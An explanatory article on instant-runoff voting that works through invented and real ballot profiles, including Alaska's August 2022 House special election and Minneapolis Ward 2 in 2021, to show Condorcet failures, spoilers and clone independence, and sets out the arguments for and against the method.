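# Instant-runoff voting: its known failures, how often they occur in real elections, and how to test for them

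## How instant-runoff voting counts ballots and what counts as a failure

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects one person from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. If more than half of the voters rank the same candidate first, that candidate wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest first preferences drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. Officials repeat this until a candidate holds a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. Americans usually call the method ranked-choice voting, Australians call it preferential voting and the British call it the alternative vote. According to the MIT Election Lab, the architect William Robert Ware devised it in the 1870s by adapting the single transferable vote, which fills several seats at once, to elect a single winner.

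Supporters like IRV because a voter can put a minor candidate first and still have a say between the major ones. But voting theorists have proved that IRV can reject a candidate whom voters prefer to every rival, and that it can make a winner lose because some voters ranked that winner higher. How much these failures matter depends largely on how often they happen, and measuring that requires knowing exactly how the count works.

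### A count of 100 ballots

Suppose Adams, Baker and Clark are running for mayor in a town with 100 voters. Voters may rank as many candidates as they like. The table gives the ballot profile, which is the number of voters who cast each ranking.

| Ranking | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Clark | 27 |
| Adams, Clark, Baker | 4 |
| Adams only | 9 |
| Baker, Adams, Clark | 9 |
| Baker, Clark, Adams | 14 |
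| Baker only | 6 |
| Clark, Baker, Adams | 22 |
| Clark, Adams, Baker | 3 |
| Clark only | 6 |

Adams has 40 first preferences, Clark 31 and Baker 29. Nobody has the 51 needed for a majority, so Baker, in last place, is eliminated. Of Baker's 29 ballots, 9 go to Adams and 14 to Clark. The other 6 list nobody else, so they become exhausted ballots, which no longer count because every candidate on them has been eliminated.

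That leaves Adams with 49 and Clark with 45. Adams has a majority of the 94 remaining ballots and becomes mayor with the support of 49 of the 100 people who voted. The count never used the second choices of the 71 voters who ranked Adams or Clark first.

### Head-to-head comparisons

The profile still contains those unread second choices, so we can compare any two candidates by counting the ballots that rank each above the other. Baker ranks above Adams on 51 ballots (the 29 with Baker first and the 22 that rank Clark, Baker, Adams). Adams ranks above Baker on 43 (40 plus 3). The 6 voters who listed only Clark expressed no preference between Adams and Baker.

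| Pair | For the first | For the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker against Adams | 51 | 43 | 6 |
| Baker against Clark | 56 | 35 | 9 |
| Adams against Clark | 49 | 45 | 6 |

Baker beats both rivals one-on-one. Voting theorists call such a candidate the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied the idea. Baker came last on first preferences. Some elections have no Condorcet winner because the results form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

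The "no preference" column relies on the convention that all candidates a voter leaves off are tied for last place on that ballot, which Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) use in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*. A voter who ranked only Clark may well have had a preference between Adams and Baker, but the ballot doesn't record it. When many voters rank only one candidate, the head-to-head results from the recorded rankings could differ from the electorate's full opinion.

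### Where public elections use it and how the rules differ

Australia elects its House of Representatives this way and requires a full ranking. *Preferential Voting in Single Member Electorates*, from ECANZ, the council of Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities, defines a valid ballot as one with a number 1 and consecutive numbers for the remaining candidates, though the voter may leave the last square blank. Australian officials would reject the 21 ballots in the invented town that name one candidate. Adams would still win on the other 79, by 40 to 39, and no ballot could exhaust. In a real Australian election, most of those 21 voters would presumably have filled in the rest. Some state rules are less strict. According to ECANZ's *Preferential Voting Systems*, New South Wales requires only a first preference for its lower house, and Tasmania sets a minimum number of preferences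 for its upper house.

Elsewhere, voters can usually rank as few candidates as they like, but often a limit stops them from ranking as many as they want. Papua New Guinea, which adopted the method after its 2002 election, has voters rank exactly three candidates (Wood, Laveil and Kabuni, 2022, *What has limited preferential voting changed in Papua New Guinea?*). Minneapolis allows up to three (City of Minneapolis, *Ranked choice voting (RCV)*), New York City up to five (NYC Votes, *NYC uses ranked choice voting for local offices*), and San Francisco up to ten (City of San Francisco, *When we use ranked-choice voting*). In a crowded race, a low limit exhausts the ballots of people who would have ranked more candidates.

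In June 2026, the MIT Election Lab counted two US states that use IRV statewide, Alaska and Maine, along with three counties and 36 cities. Hawaii uses it for some special elections. *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting* (Skinner, 2026) lists 19 states that ban the method, but Alaskans voted down a repeal in November 2026 for the second time in two years (Lopez, 2026, *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*).

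Americans use "ranked-choice voting" for some elections with several winners as well as for IRV. *Where will ranked choice voting be used in the 2026 elections?* (Oberstaedt and Huang, 2026), a list from the advocacy group FairVote, marks the City Council election in Portland, Oregon, as having several winners. These elections count votes differently, so IRV failure rates should exclude them.

Places that use IRV also differ in what happens before the ranked vote. Under rules published by the Alaska Division of Elections, Alaska first holds a single primary open to all candidates, in which each voter picks one, and the top four advance to a ranked general election. Maine voters rank candidates in party primaries, but in general elections they do so only for federal offices, because the state constitution awards the governorship and legislative seats to whoever has the most votes. The Maine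 Department of the Secretary of State's *Ranked-choice Voting (RCV)* traces this limit to a 2017 opinion of the state's highest court. The court reached the same conclusion in April 2026, according to Gigafact's *Is ranked-choice voting used in Maine's general election for governor?* (2026). New York City uses ranking only in primaries and special elections for city offices. Minneapolis has no primary and puts all candidates on one November ballot, which KARE 11, a local television station, describes as the general practice in Minnesota's ranked-choice cities. These differences affect the chance of a failure, because with only two candidates IRV is an ordinary majority vote and the eliminations can't go wrong.

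Ireland elects its president by what its law calls the single transferable vote, which is IRV when there is one seat to fill. A candidate who reaches half of all valid votes plus one wins, and this threshold does not change as ballots are exhausted. If nobody reaches it, the count continues until one candidate is left, according to RTÉ's *How votes are counted in an Irish presidential election* (2025). In Maine, the count continues until two candidates remain, and the one with more votes wins. Either stopping rule would produce the same winner, but the choice of rule changes the final percentage that officials announce.

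Under the Maine Legislature's *Determination of winner in election for an office elected by ranked-choice voting*, a ballot is exhausted, and stops counting, if it ranks no remaining candidate, gives two candidates the same ranking at the point where it would next count, or skips two or more rankings in a row before that point. Alaska's rules are much the same. Anyone recounting an election from the published ballots must apply these rules exactly to match the official totals.

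### What the rule guarantees

In all of these versions, a candidate with a majority of first preferences wins. Some places keep eliminating candidates after that point. Australia does so in every seat to publish a result between the two main parties. The extra rounds cannot change the winner, because a ballot stays with its candidate until that candidate is eliminated, so a majority cannot shrink.

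IRV also never elects a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison, because the winner must beat the runner-up head-to-head in the final round. Clark, for example, reached the final round but could not have won it, because Clark loses to both Adams and Baker. An election in which each voter marks one name and the most votes win can elect such a candidate.

A voter cannot hurt a candidate by ranking others below them. According to Alaska's instructions to voters, a second choice counts only after the first choice has been eliminated. So the 27 voters who ranked Adams, Baker, Clark did not hurt Adams by ranking Baker second.

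This last guarantee is incompatible with always electing the Condorcet winner when there is one. If the town had used a rule that does so, the 27 voters would have made Adams lose by ranking Baker second, because those second choices put Baker ahead of Clark. Had the 27 listed Adams alone, Clark would have beaten Baker 35 to 29, the three head-to-head results would have formed a cycle, and Adams might have won, depending on how the rule breaks cycles. No rule can both elect the Condorcet winner every time and guarantee that ranking a lower choice never hurts a higher one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved the much more general result that, with three or more candidates, no rule based on rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable demands. Since every alternative also has possible failures, the mere possibility of a failure is not enough reason to reject a rule.

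### What counts as a failure

Graham-Squire and McCune test American elections for the following, and other researchers use much the same list.

- Condorcet failure: the election has a Condorcet winner and elects someone else. When that candidate stands between two others and has wide acceptance but few first preferences, the name for it is center squeeze.
- Spoiler: a losing candidate, or a set of them, whose removal would change the winner.
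- Upward monotonicity failure: ranking the winner higher on some ballots would make the winner lose.
- Downward monotonicity failure: ranking a loser lower on some ballots would make that loser win.
- No-show failure: a group of voters would have got a result they prefer by not voting.
- Compromise failure: a group of voters could have stopped a worse candidate by ranking a less-liked one first.
- Majority failure: because of exhausted ballots, the winner ends with less than half of all votes cast.

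Instant-runoff voting transfers votes so that a candidate who trails in the first round can still win. Such a win does not count as a failure, although people sometimes mistake it for one. The MIT Election Lab's account of the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, makes this mistake when it equates failing the monotonicity test with a trailing candidate overtaking the first-round leader.

Every failure on the list except the majority failure depends on the order in which candidates are eliminated. In the invented town, Baker trails Clark by two votes. If two of the 22 voters who ranked Clark, Baker, Adams had put Baker first, Baker would have 31 votes and Clark 29, so Clark would be eliminated. Twenty of Clark's ballots would go to Baker, 3 would go to Adams and 6 would exhaust, and Baker would win 51 to 43. Adams would lose despite leading the first round by nine votes, because two voters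 switched the order of the other two candidates.

A close race for second place can do this only if the two possible finals have different winners, as they do here, where Adams beats Clark but loses to Baker. A Condorcet failure can happen without a close race, since Baker could have trailed by ten votes and still been the Condorcet winner. But a narrow gap allows a few voters to change the winner by ranking a candidate higher or lower, or by not voting.

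Real counts can also depend on small margins. The Australian Electoral Commission's *How the House of Representatives result is determined* prints the full count for the Tasmanian seat of Denison in 2010. Andrew Wilkie, an independent, was third on first preferences with 21.26 percent. After the first elimination, he led the last-placed Green candidate by 1,485 votes. If 743 of the voters whose ballots were then counting for Wilkie had ranked the Green candidate above him, he would have been eliminated next. Instead the Green candidate was eliminated, 6,635 of the Green candidate's votes passed to Wilkie, and two rounds later he beat Labor by 33,217 to 31,642. The published table cannot show whether a failure occurred, because it omits the lower rankings on ballots that never transferred. Checking requires the individual ballots, which Maine, for example, must by law post online.

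None of the failures on the list can happen when a candidate has a majority of first preferences. Suppose Adams had started with 51. Adams would keep all 51 ballots if a loser left the race, and would still have at least 51 if some voters ranked Adams higher or a loser lower. Only voters who prefer someone else to Adams might gain by staying home or by compromising, and the 51 all rank Adams first. Catherine Connolly won the Irish presidency in 2025 on the first count, with 914,143 of 1,442,698 valid votes according to the official return, *24 October 2025 Presidential election*, so none of the seven failures could occur in her election.

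Every published failure rate depends on which elections are included. Graham-Squire and McCune include only elections that went to a second round, 182 in total. Also counting elections won in the first round would make any failure look rarer.

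## When the candidate who beats every rival is eliminated

In the invented town, Baker beat both rivals one-on-one but was eliminated first. The usual cause of such an elimination is a center squeeze, in which rivals on either side of a candidate take most of the first preferences.

### Three candidates on a line

Suppose 100 voters are spaced evenly along a line from 0 on the political left to 100 on the right. The candidates are Lee at 30, Moss at 50 and Reed at 66, and every voter ranks them from nearest to farthest.

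The point halfway between Lee and Moss is 40, so the 40 voters to the left of it rank Lee first. The point halfway between Moss and Reed is 58, so the 42 voters to the right of it rank Reed first. The 18 voters in between rank Moss first, so Moss is eliminated. Reed then beats Lee 52 to 48. But Moss would have won head-to-head against either of them, beating Lee 60 to 40 and Reed 58 to 42.

Against Lee alone, Moss gets every vote to the right of 40, including all of Reed's. In the first round, Moss gets only the votes between 40 and 58. That stretch is half as wide as the distance between Lee and Reed wherever Moss stands between them, so Moss can't gain first preferences by moving within that range. If Lee and Reed were equally far from the center, Moss would come last whenever they each stood less than about 33 points from it. Two rivals near the center can therefore cause a candidate between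 them to be eliminated even when many voters are moderate. If most voters are near the two ends, rivals farther out can do the same.

*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) extends the idea to models with more than one political dimension. It also identifies a center squeeze in real ballots from the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, Sydney, where IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner.

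Moss wins both head-to-heads because the voter in the middle of the line is closest to Moss. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that on such a line the middle voter's favorite always beats every other candidate head-to-head. His theorem requires only single-peaked preferences, not exact distances. Preferences are single-peaked when each voter likes candidates less and less moving away from their favorite in either direction.

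*Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) gives a short proof that when an odd number of voters are lined up from left to right by their favorites, the middle voter's favorite, M, beats every rival. The middle voter and everyone to that voter's left have either M or someone further left as their favorite. Moving right from their favorite, they reach M before any rival to the right of M, so they prefer M to that rival. They make up more than half of the voters, so M wins. The same reasoning in the other direction shows that M beats any rival to the left. With an even number of voters, M can tie but not lose.

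The proof requires complete ballots. Suppose 40 voters list only Lee, 25 list only Moss, and 35 rank Reed, Moss, Lee. These voters could all have positions on the line, with Lee's supporters preferring Moss to Reed. But the recorded votes form a cycle: Moss beats Lee 60 to 40, Lee beats Reed 40 to 35, and Reed beats Moss 35 to 25. If Lee's supporters had all ranked Moss second, Moss would have beaten Reed 65 to 35 and there would have been no cycle.

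### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held a special election on August 16, 2022, to replace Don Young, its only member of the US House, who had died in March. It was the state's first election under IRV. The ballot had three candidates: Mary Peltola, a Democrat and former state legislator; Sarah Palin, a Republican former governor who had run for vice president in 2008; and Nick Begich, a Republican less extreme than Palin, from a well-known political family. A fourth candidate, the independent Al Gross, had withdrawn.

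Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, computed the ballot profile from the state's cast vote record, the published file of individual anonymous ballots. They excluded write-in candidates and combined ballots that rank two candidates with those that also rank the third, since the third ranking adds no information.

| Ranking | Ballots |
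|---|---|
| Begich, Palin, Peltola | 27,053 |
| Begich, Peltola, Palin | 15,467 |
| Begich only | 11,290 |
| Palin, Begich, Peltola | 34,049 |
| Palin, Peltola, Begich | 3,652 |
| Palin only | 21,272 |
| Peltola, Begich, Palin | 47,407 |
| Peltola, Palin, Begich | 4,645 |
| Peltola only | 23,747 |

Peltola had 75,799 first preferences, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Nobody had a majority of the 188,582 ballots, so Begich was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, and the other 11,290 were exhausted. Peltola won by 91,266 to 86,026.

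Begich ranks above Peltola on 87,859 ballots, the 53,810 that rank him first plus the 34,049 that rank Palin first and him second. Peltola ranks above Begich on 79,451 ballots, the 75,799 that rank her first plus the 3,652 that rank Palin first and her second. The same method gives the other two comparisons.

| Pair | For the first | For the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich against Peltola | 87,859 | 79,451 | 21,272 |
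| Begich against Palin | 101,217 | 63,618 | 23,747 |
| Peltola against Palin | 91,266 | 86,026 | 11,290 |

Begich was the Condorcet winner, and Palin lost to both Begich and Peltola. The later survey of American elections by Graham-Squire and McCune uses a slightly different profile, in which no row differs by more than 35 ballots. Its text gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, but its own table adds up to 87,888. The error makes Begich's lead look like about 13,500 votes instead of about 8,400.

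The ballots fit a line with Peltola on the left, Begich in the middle and Palin on the right. Only 8,297 voters, or 4.4 percent, ranked one end first and the other second. If we order the ballots along this line by first preference, the middle ballot ranks Begich first, so he is the candidate identified by Black's theorem.

Begich missed the final round by 5,163 votes. Because the gap was small, the same ballots also show other failures of instant-runoff voting. For example, Begich would have won if several thousand Palin supporters had stayed home. Graham-Squire and McCune attribute the result partly to the race's unusual circumstances, in that two Republicans split their party's vote in a state that usually elects a Republican to this seat, and one of them, Palin, was exceptionally polarizing.

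### The rerun and the votes on repeal

The same three candidates ran again in November 2022 for the full term, along with a Libertarian. Peltola, now the incumbent, had 128,553 first preferences, Palin had 67,866 and Begich 61,513. Begich was again eliminated before the final round, and Peltola beat Palin 137,263 to 112,471. But this time IRV elected the Condorcet winner, because Peltola would also have beaten Begich one-on-one. He trailed her by 67,040 first preferences, and only about 73,500 voters had ranked someone else first. To beat her, he would have needed at least nine in ten of those voters, even if she had gained none of them. In August, fewer than six in ten Palin supporters had ranked him second.

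In 2024, without Palin on the ballot, Begich beat Peltola in the final round with 51.2 percent. That is close to his share in the August 2022 ballots, where 52.5 percent of voters who ranked at least one of the two preferred him to her, although far more people voted in 2024. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports that he kept the seat in November 2026 with 51 percent in the final round.

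Republicans attacked the voting method after the special election. Palin called it "crazy," and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called it a scam. A November 2024 ballot measure to repeal it failed by 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230, after a recount requested by the state Republican Party (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's office, 2024, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*). A second attempt in November 2026 failed by 54 to 46 percent.

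These votes are weak evidence of what Alaskans think of Condorcet failures. The 2026 measure would have brought back party primaries and single-choice general elections, and also repealed rules on disclosing political donations (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Begich would probably have lost in August 2022 under the older system too. Palin had more first preferences, so she would likely have been the Republican nominee, and Peltola beat her.

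### The case for electing Begich

Foley and Maskin argue that a Condorcet winner should always win. Electing anyone else, they say, conflicts with majority rule because more voters prefer the Condorcet winner to that person than the reverse. They also think elections should favor a compromise candidate over either extreme.

They support this with an invented election in which 45 percent of voters rank Red, Purple, Blue, 25 percent rank Purple, Red, Blue, and 30 percent rank Blue, Purple, Red. IRV eliminates Purple, and Red beats Blue 70 to 30. If Blue's supporters then turn against him and rank Purple, Red, Blue instead, Purple has 55 percent of first preferences and should obviously win. But no voter has changed their mind about Red and Purple. If Purple deserves to beat Red in the second election, Red shouldn't beat Purple in the first just because some voters liked Blue, who had no good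 claim to win either time.

In Alaska, Palin was in Blue's position. If her supporters had ranked her last and kept the other candidates in the same order, Begich would have had 87,859 first preferences and Peltola 79,451.

This argument relies on one of Arrow's conditions, that the choice between two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two. Supporters of IRV can reject that condition and point out that no reasonable rule meets it in a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then whoever wins would lose to someone if the third candidate left the race. Foley and Maskin reply that cycles are rare. They count a Condorcet winner in all but two of 185 American ranked-choice elections without a first-round majority. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) also finds few cycles in elections simulated from survey data, with a Condorcet winner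 in more than 99 percent of them.

Foley and Maskin also worry about candidates who never run. Rob Portman, a traditional Republican senator from Ohio, retired in 2022 instead of facing a primary that he would probably have lost to a candidate backed by Donald Trump. JD Vance won that primary and then the seat. Foley and Maskin guess that if Portman had run as an independent, 46 percent of voters would have ranked Vance first, 38 percent the Democrat Tim Ryan, and 16 percent Portman. IRV would have eliminated Portman and elected Vance. On their guesses, though, Portman would have beaten Vance 54 to 46 and Ryan 62 to 38. (Their text prints 60 to 40 for the second comparison, but their percentages add up to 62 and 38.)

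If centrists stay out of races because they expect to be squeezed out, recorded elections will understate how much IRV disadvantages them. The Ohio numbers are guesses, so we can't use them to measure how often this happens. Other researchers have tried to estimate the effect by simulating polarized electorates.

### The case for electing Peltola

*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) defends Peltola's victory. Two of its four authors work at FairVote, which campaigns for IRV. The paper points out that we can also describe IRV as a set of head-to-head comparisons, each of which leaves out voters whose favorite among the remaining candidates is neither of the two.

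Begich finished third. When IRV compared him with Peltola, it excluded voters who ranked Palin first, because Palin was still in the race, and Peltola won 75,799 to 53,810. His comparison with Palin likewise excluded voters who ranked Peltola first, and Palin won 58,973 to 53,810. IRV compared Peltola with Palin only after eliminating Begich, so his supporters counted too. Hyman and colleagues call the votes in these restricted comparisons core support, and they prove that IRV is the only rule that always ranks the candidates in line with it.

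They justify leaving voters out by appealing to freedom of association, which lets a political party keep outsiders from voting in its primary. By the same principle, they argue, it may be right that Peltola's supporters had no say in the choice between two Republicans, and that Palin's supporters, who tended to support Trump, had no say between Begich and Peltola, the two choices of voters who opposed him. Begich's supporters did get a say between Peltola and Palin, and they seem to have been more willing to back another candidate. Seventy-nine percent of them ranked a second candidate, compared with 69 percent of Peltola's supporters and 64 percent of Palin's.

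IRV never used the second choices of the 34,049 Palin supporters who ranked Begich second, although ranking him was a way of choosing to associate with him. Leaving out a Palin supporter who saw no difference between Begich and Peltola does no harm. Which voters IRV leaves out also depends on who happens to be last. With 5,164 fewer votes, Palin would have been eliminated first, and her remaining supporters would have helped choose between Begich and Peltola, with the same politics and the same right to associate. A general election is also a poor match for a party primary because it chooses a representative for everyone.

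Hyman and colleagues accept that their argument depends on political context that ballots don't record. It would be hard to apply to a nonpartisan city council race, where IRV leaves voters out in the same way.

Peltola's better claim may be that more voters ranked her first, 40 percent compared with 29 percent for Begich. Head-to-head comparisons don't measure how strongly voters feel, as Foley and Maskin acknowledge. But first preferences measure this only crudely, since a voter may barely prefer their first choice to their second.

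Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, estimates that Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, but that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to a head-to-head comparison.

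### What the ballots leave unknown

Both sides rely on rankings that voters made under IRV, and voters might have ranked the candidates differently under another rule. If Alaska had promised to elect the Condorcet winner, some of Peltola's supporters might have ranked Palin above Begich to stop Begich from winning. If 18,800 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first, Begich second and Palin third had done so, Palin would have beaten Begich head-to-head, creating a cycle. Foley and Maskin analyze a similar case and propose a way of breaking cycles that would still elect Begich.

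Many voters also ranked only one candidate. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) describes Begich as the choice of a majority of voters over Peltola, but the 87,859 voters who preferred him to her cast 46.6 percent of all ballots. They were a majority only of the voters who expressed a preference between the two. Peltola likewise beat Palin with 48.4 percent of all ballots.

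Campaigns can affect how many voters rank a second candidate. In the 2026 race for governor, Republican politicians urged their supporters to rank several Republicans. Huang reports that more than 67 percent of voters who ranked a Republican first also ranked a second candidate, compared with only 25 percent of those who ranked the sole Democrat first.

In August 2022, 21,272 people voted only for Palin, far more than Begich's head-to-head lead of 8,408 over Peltola. If all of them had chosen between Begich, a Republican like Palin, and Peltola, a Democrat, Peltola would have needed about 70 percent of them to overtake him. Among Palin supporters who did rank a second candidate, 90 percent chose Begich, although the Palin-only voters may have been different. The missing rankings could not have changed Begich's win over Palin, because his lead of 37,599 is larger than the number of ballots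 that listed only Peltola, 23,747.

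## When a losing candidate changes the winner

Palin was a spoiler in Alaska's August 2022 election, because without her on the ballot Begich would have beaten Peltola. To test for a spoiler, we remove one or more losing candidates from every ballot, move the remaining candidates up in the same order, and count again to see whether someone else wins. A losing candidate can be a spoiler regardless of how many votes they got or why they ran.

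Graham-Squire and McCune note that people define "spoiler" in different ways. In everyday politics, it often means a minor candidate who "takes votes" from a major one, or someone a party puts up to divide or confuse the other side's supporters. Alaska had an alleged example of each in November 2026. In *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska's bigger spoiler*, Hanson (2026) applied the word to Hafner, a Democrat who ran for the US House from federal prison and had 7.3 percent of the vote on election night. The state Democratic Party was backing an independent, Bill Hill, who trailed Begich by 9 points. Adding Hafner's votes to Hill's would have cut the gap to under 2 points. In the Senate race, a second Dan Sullivan ran against the senator of that name. On the ballots that Alaskans cast, neither Hafner nor the second Sullivan changed the winner.

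### Why minor candidates cannot spoil the count

The candidate whom IRV eliminates first is never a spoiler, because that candidate's ballots go to the same next choices whether the candidate is removed before the count or eliminated in the first round.

The same protection covers a group of minor candidates whose combined first preferences are fewer than those of each major candidate. A major candidate keeps every first preference until eliminated. Until then, minor candidates can gain votes only from one another, so none can hold more than the group's total. IRV therefore eliminates the whole group before any major candidate. If some of the group had not run, the count would still come down to the same major candidates, each holding the same ballots.

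In the 2026 House race, Begich had 47.5 percent of first preferences and Hill 41.7 percent, according to Huang. Everyone else together had less than 11 percent, so the final would have been Begich against Hill with or without Hafner. Begich won it 51.35 to 48.65. Of Hafner's ballots, 45 percent went to Hill, 6 percent went to Begich, and the rest ranked neither. Based on his election-night share, the ballots that ranked neither were about 3.5 percent of all votes, more than Begich's margin. If Hafner had not run, some of these voters might have chosen Hill and others might have skipped the race. The ballots don't record what they would have done, so we can't rule out that Hafner changed the result.

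The protection ends when a third candidate is strong enough to outlast a major one, as Palin outlasted Begich.

### Three candidates: a spoiler means the Condorcet winner did not win

A three-candidate election has a spoiler exactly when the IRV winner is not the Condorcet winner. This cannot happen when a candidate has a majority of first preferences, so we only need to consider elections that go to a second round. We call the winner W, the runner-up R, and the candidate eliminated first E, and we ignore exact ties.

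Removing E doesn't change the winner, and removing both losers leaves only W. So the winner can change only if we remove R alone, which leaves W against E. There are two cases.

- If W beats E, then W still wins and there is no spoiler. W also beat R in the final round, so W is the Condorcet winner.
- If E beats W, then E wins once R is gone, so R is a spoiler. W lost a head-to-head comparison, so W is not the Condorcet winner.

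The spoiler in a three-candidate election is therefore always the runner-up, as Palin was.

Half of this result holds for any number of candidates. If the winner loses head-to-head to some candidate X, removing everyone except those two elects X. So, as *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) points out, every IRV election whose winner is not a Condorcet winner has a spoiler effect, even if no Condorcet winner exists. With many candidates, though, the "spoiler" may be a large group of losing candidates rather than one.

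### Four candidates: removing a loser can unseat a Condorcet winner

The other half fails with four candidates. Suppose the candidates, from left to right politically, are Lee, Moss, Reed and Stone, and 100 people vote as follows.

| Ranking | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Lee, Moss, Reed, Stone | 35 |
| Moss, Lee, Reed, Stone | 10 |
| Moss, Reed, Stone, Lee | 11 |
| Reed, Moss, Stone, Lee | 20 |
| Stone, Reed, Moss, Lee | 24 |

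Moss is the Condorcet winner, beating Lee 65 to 35, Reed 56 to 44 and Stone 76 to 24. IRV also elects Moss. Reed goes out first with 20 votes, all of which pass to Moss. Stone goes out next with 24, and Moss beats Lee 65 to 35.

If Stone does not run, the 24 Stone supporters rank Reed first, so Reed has 44 votes, Lee 35 and Moss 21. IRV eliminates Moss, and Reed beats Lee 55 to 45. Stone is therefore a spoiler, even though the candidate who wins when Stone runs is the Condorcet winner.

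Stone took votes from Reed in the everyday sense, and Stone's supporters got Moss when they would have preferred Reed. But Stone's candidacy also prevented a center squeeze, so someone who thinks the Condorcet winner should win would be glad that Stone ran. A rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would choose Moss whether or not Stone ran, because removing one candidate does not change the head-to-head results among the others.

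### Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021

In November 2021, five candidates ran for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis City Council. IRV first eliminated the two weakest, Guy Gaskin and Tom Anderson, leaving Yusra Arab, Robin Worlobah and Cam Gordon. McCune and McCune (2021) give the ballots at that point in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*.

| Ranking | Ballots |
|---|---|
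| Arab, Gordon, Worlobah | 908 |
| Arab, Worlobah, Gordon | 756 |
| Arab only | 1,572 |
| Worlobah, Gordon, Arab | 1,299 |
| Worlobah, Arab, Gordon | 1,088 |
| Worlobah only | 492 |
| Gordon, Arab, Worlobah | 801 |
| Gordon, Worlobah, Arab | 1,177 |
| Gordon only | 822 |

Arab had 3,236 first preferences, Worlobah 2,879 and Gordon 2,800. IRV eliminated Gordon, who was 79 votes behind Worlobah. Arab gained 801 of Gordon's ballots and Worlobah gained 1,177, so Worlobah won by 19 votes.

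| Pair | For the first | For the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlobah against Arab | 4,056 | 4,037 | 822 |
| Gordon against Worlobah | 3,708 | 3,635 | 1,572 |
| Arab against Gordon | 4,324 | 4,099 | 492 |

Head to head, Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. (McCune and McCune report 4,098 votes for Gordon against Arab, but the ballots in their table add up to 4,099.) This is a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Arab, the runner-up, is a spoiler because without Arab in the race, Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 votes to 3,635.

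The cycle depends on small margins and many missing rankings. If the 822 voters in the "Gordon only" row had split 421 to 401 for Arab over Worlobah, Arab would have won the seat by one vote and been the Condorcet winner. If the 1,572 voters in the "Arab only" row had split 823 to 749 for Worlobah over Gordon, Worlobah would have been the Condorcet winner and there would have been no spoiler. Some of these voters could not record such a preference because Minneapolis let them rank only three of the five candidates. *Ranked Choice Bedlam* suggests that the cycle might have disappeared with full rankings. It describes a "cleaner" cycle in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, where voters could rank all three candidates.

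### Does a spoiler matter in a cycle?

Ward 2 had a cycle, so under any rule that settles two-candidate races by majority, whoever won could have lost the seat if a losing candidate had not run. Arab's effect on the result is therefore not evidence that IRV works worse than other rules, but Palin's effect is, because a rule that elects Condorcet winners would have chosen Begich whether or not she ran.

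A stricter definition of a spoiler can separate these cases. *Split Cycle* (2020), which proposes a voting rule designed to resist spoilers, considers several definitions. If candidate A would win without B in the race, but B enters and wins, B is clearly not a spoiler, since B may simply be the better candidate. So a spoiler must change the winner and also lose. The paper then examines whether those two conditions are enough.

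Ward 2 suggests that it isn't. Gordon would have won without Arab, but more voters preferred Arab to Gordon, so it seems odd to say that Arab spoiled the election for Gordon. We could call a losing candidate a spoiler only if the candidate who would otherwise have won also beats them head-to-head. Palin would still be a spoiler, because more voters preferred Begich to her, but Arab would not.

With three candidates, this stricter definition covers exactly the Condorcet failures. The candidate who would win without the runner-up must beat the actual winner head to head, and under this definition must also beat the runner-up. Graham-Squire and McCune use the broader definition in their survey of American elections, so their spoiler count includes Ward 2. An estimate of how often IRV produces an avoidable spoiler should exclude cycles.

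### Clones

Parties often worry that two similar candidates will split their vote. In the extreme case, every voter ranks the two next to each other, in either order, and voting theorists call them clones. According to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026), Nicolaus Tideman introduced the idea in 1987 and showed that IRV protects against clones.

In a variation of the four-candidate example, the 20 voters who rank Reed first put Stone second and Moss third, so every voter now ranks Reed and Stone next to each other. IRV eliminates Reed and passes all 20 votes to Stone, who then has 44. It then eliminates Moss, who has 21, and Stone beats Lee 55 to 45. If Stone had not run, Reed would have beaten Lee, also 55 to 45.

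The general argument is to compare the count with both clones to the count with only one. While both are in the race, their combined vote equals what one would have alone, because each ballot counted for one would go to the other if the first weren't running. Every other candidate has the same votes in both counts.

- IRV eliminates a clone. All of that clone's votes go to the other, and the count continues as if the eliminated clone had never run.
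- IRV eliminates someone else. That candidate has fewer votes than either clone, and so fewer than a single clone with the combined vote. The same candidate would go out next if only one clone had run.

So neither of two exact clones can be a spoiler. With three or more clones, removing one may change which of the others wins, but it cannot make someone outside the group win.

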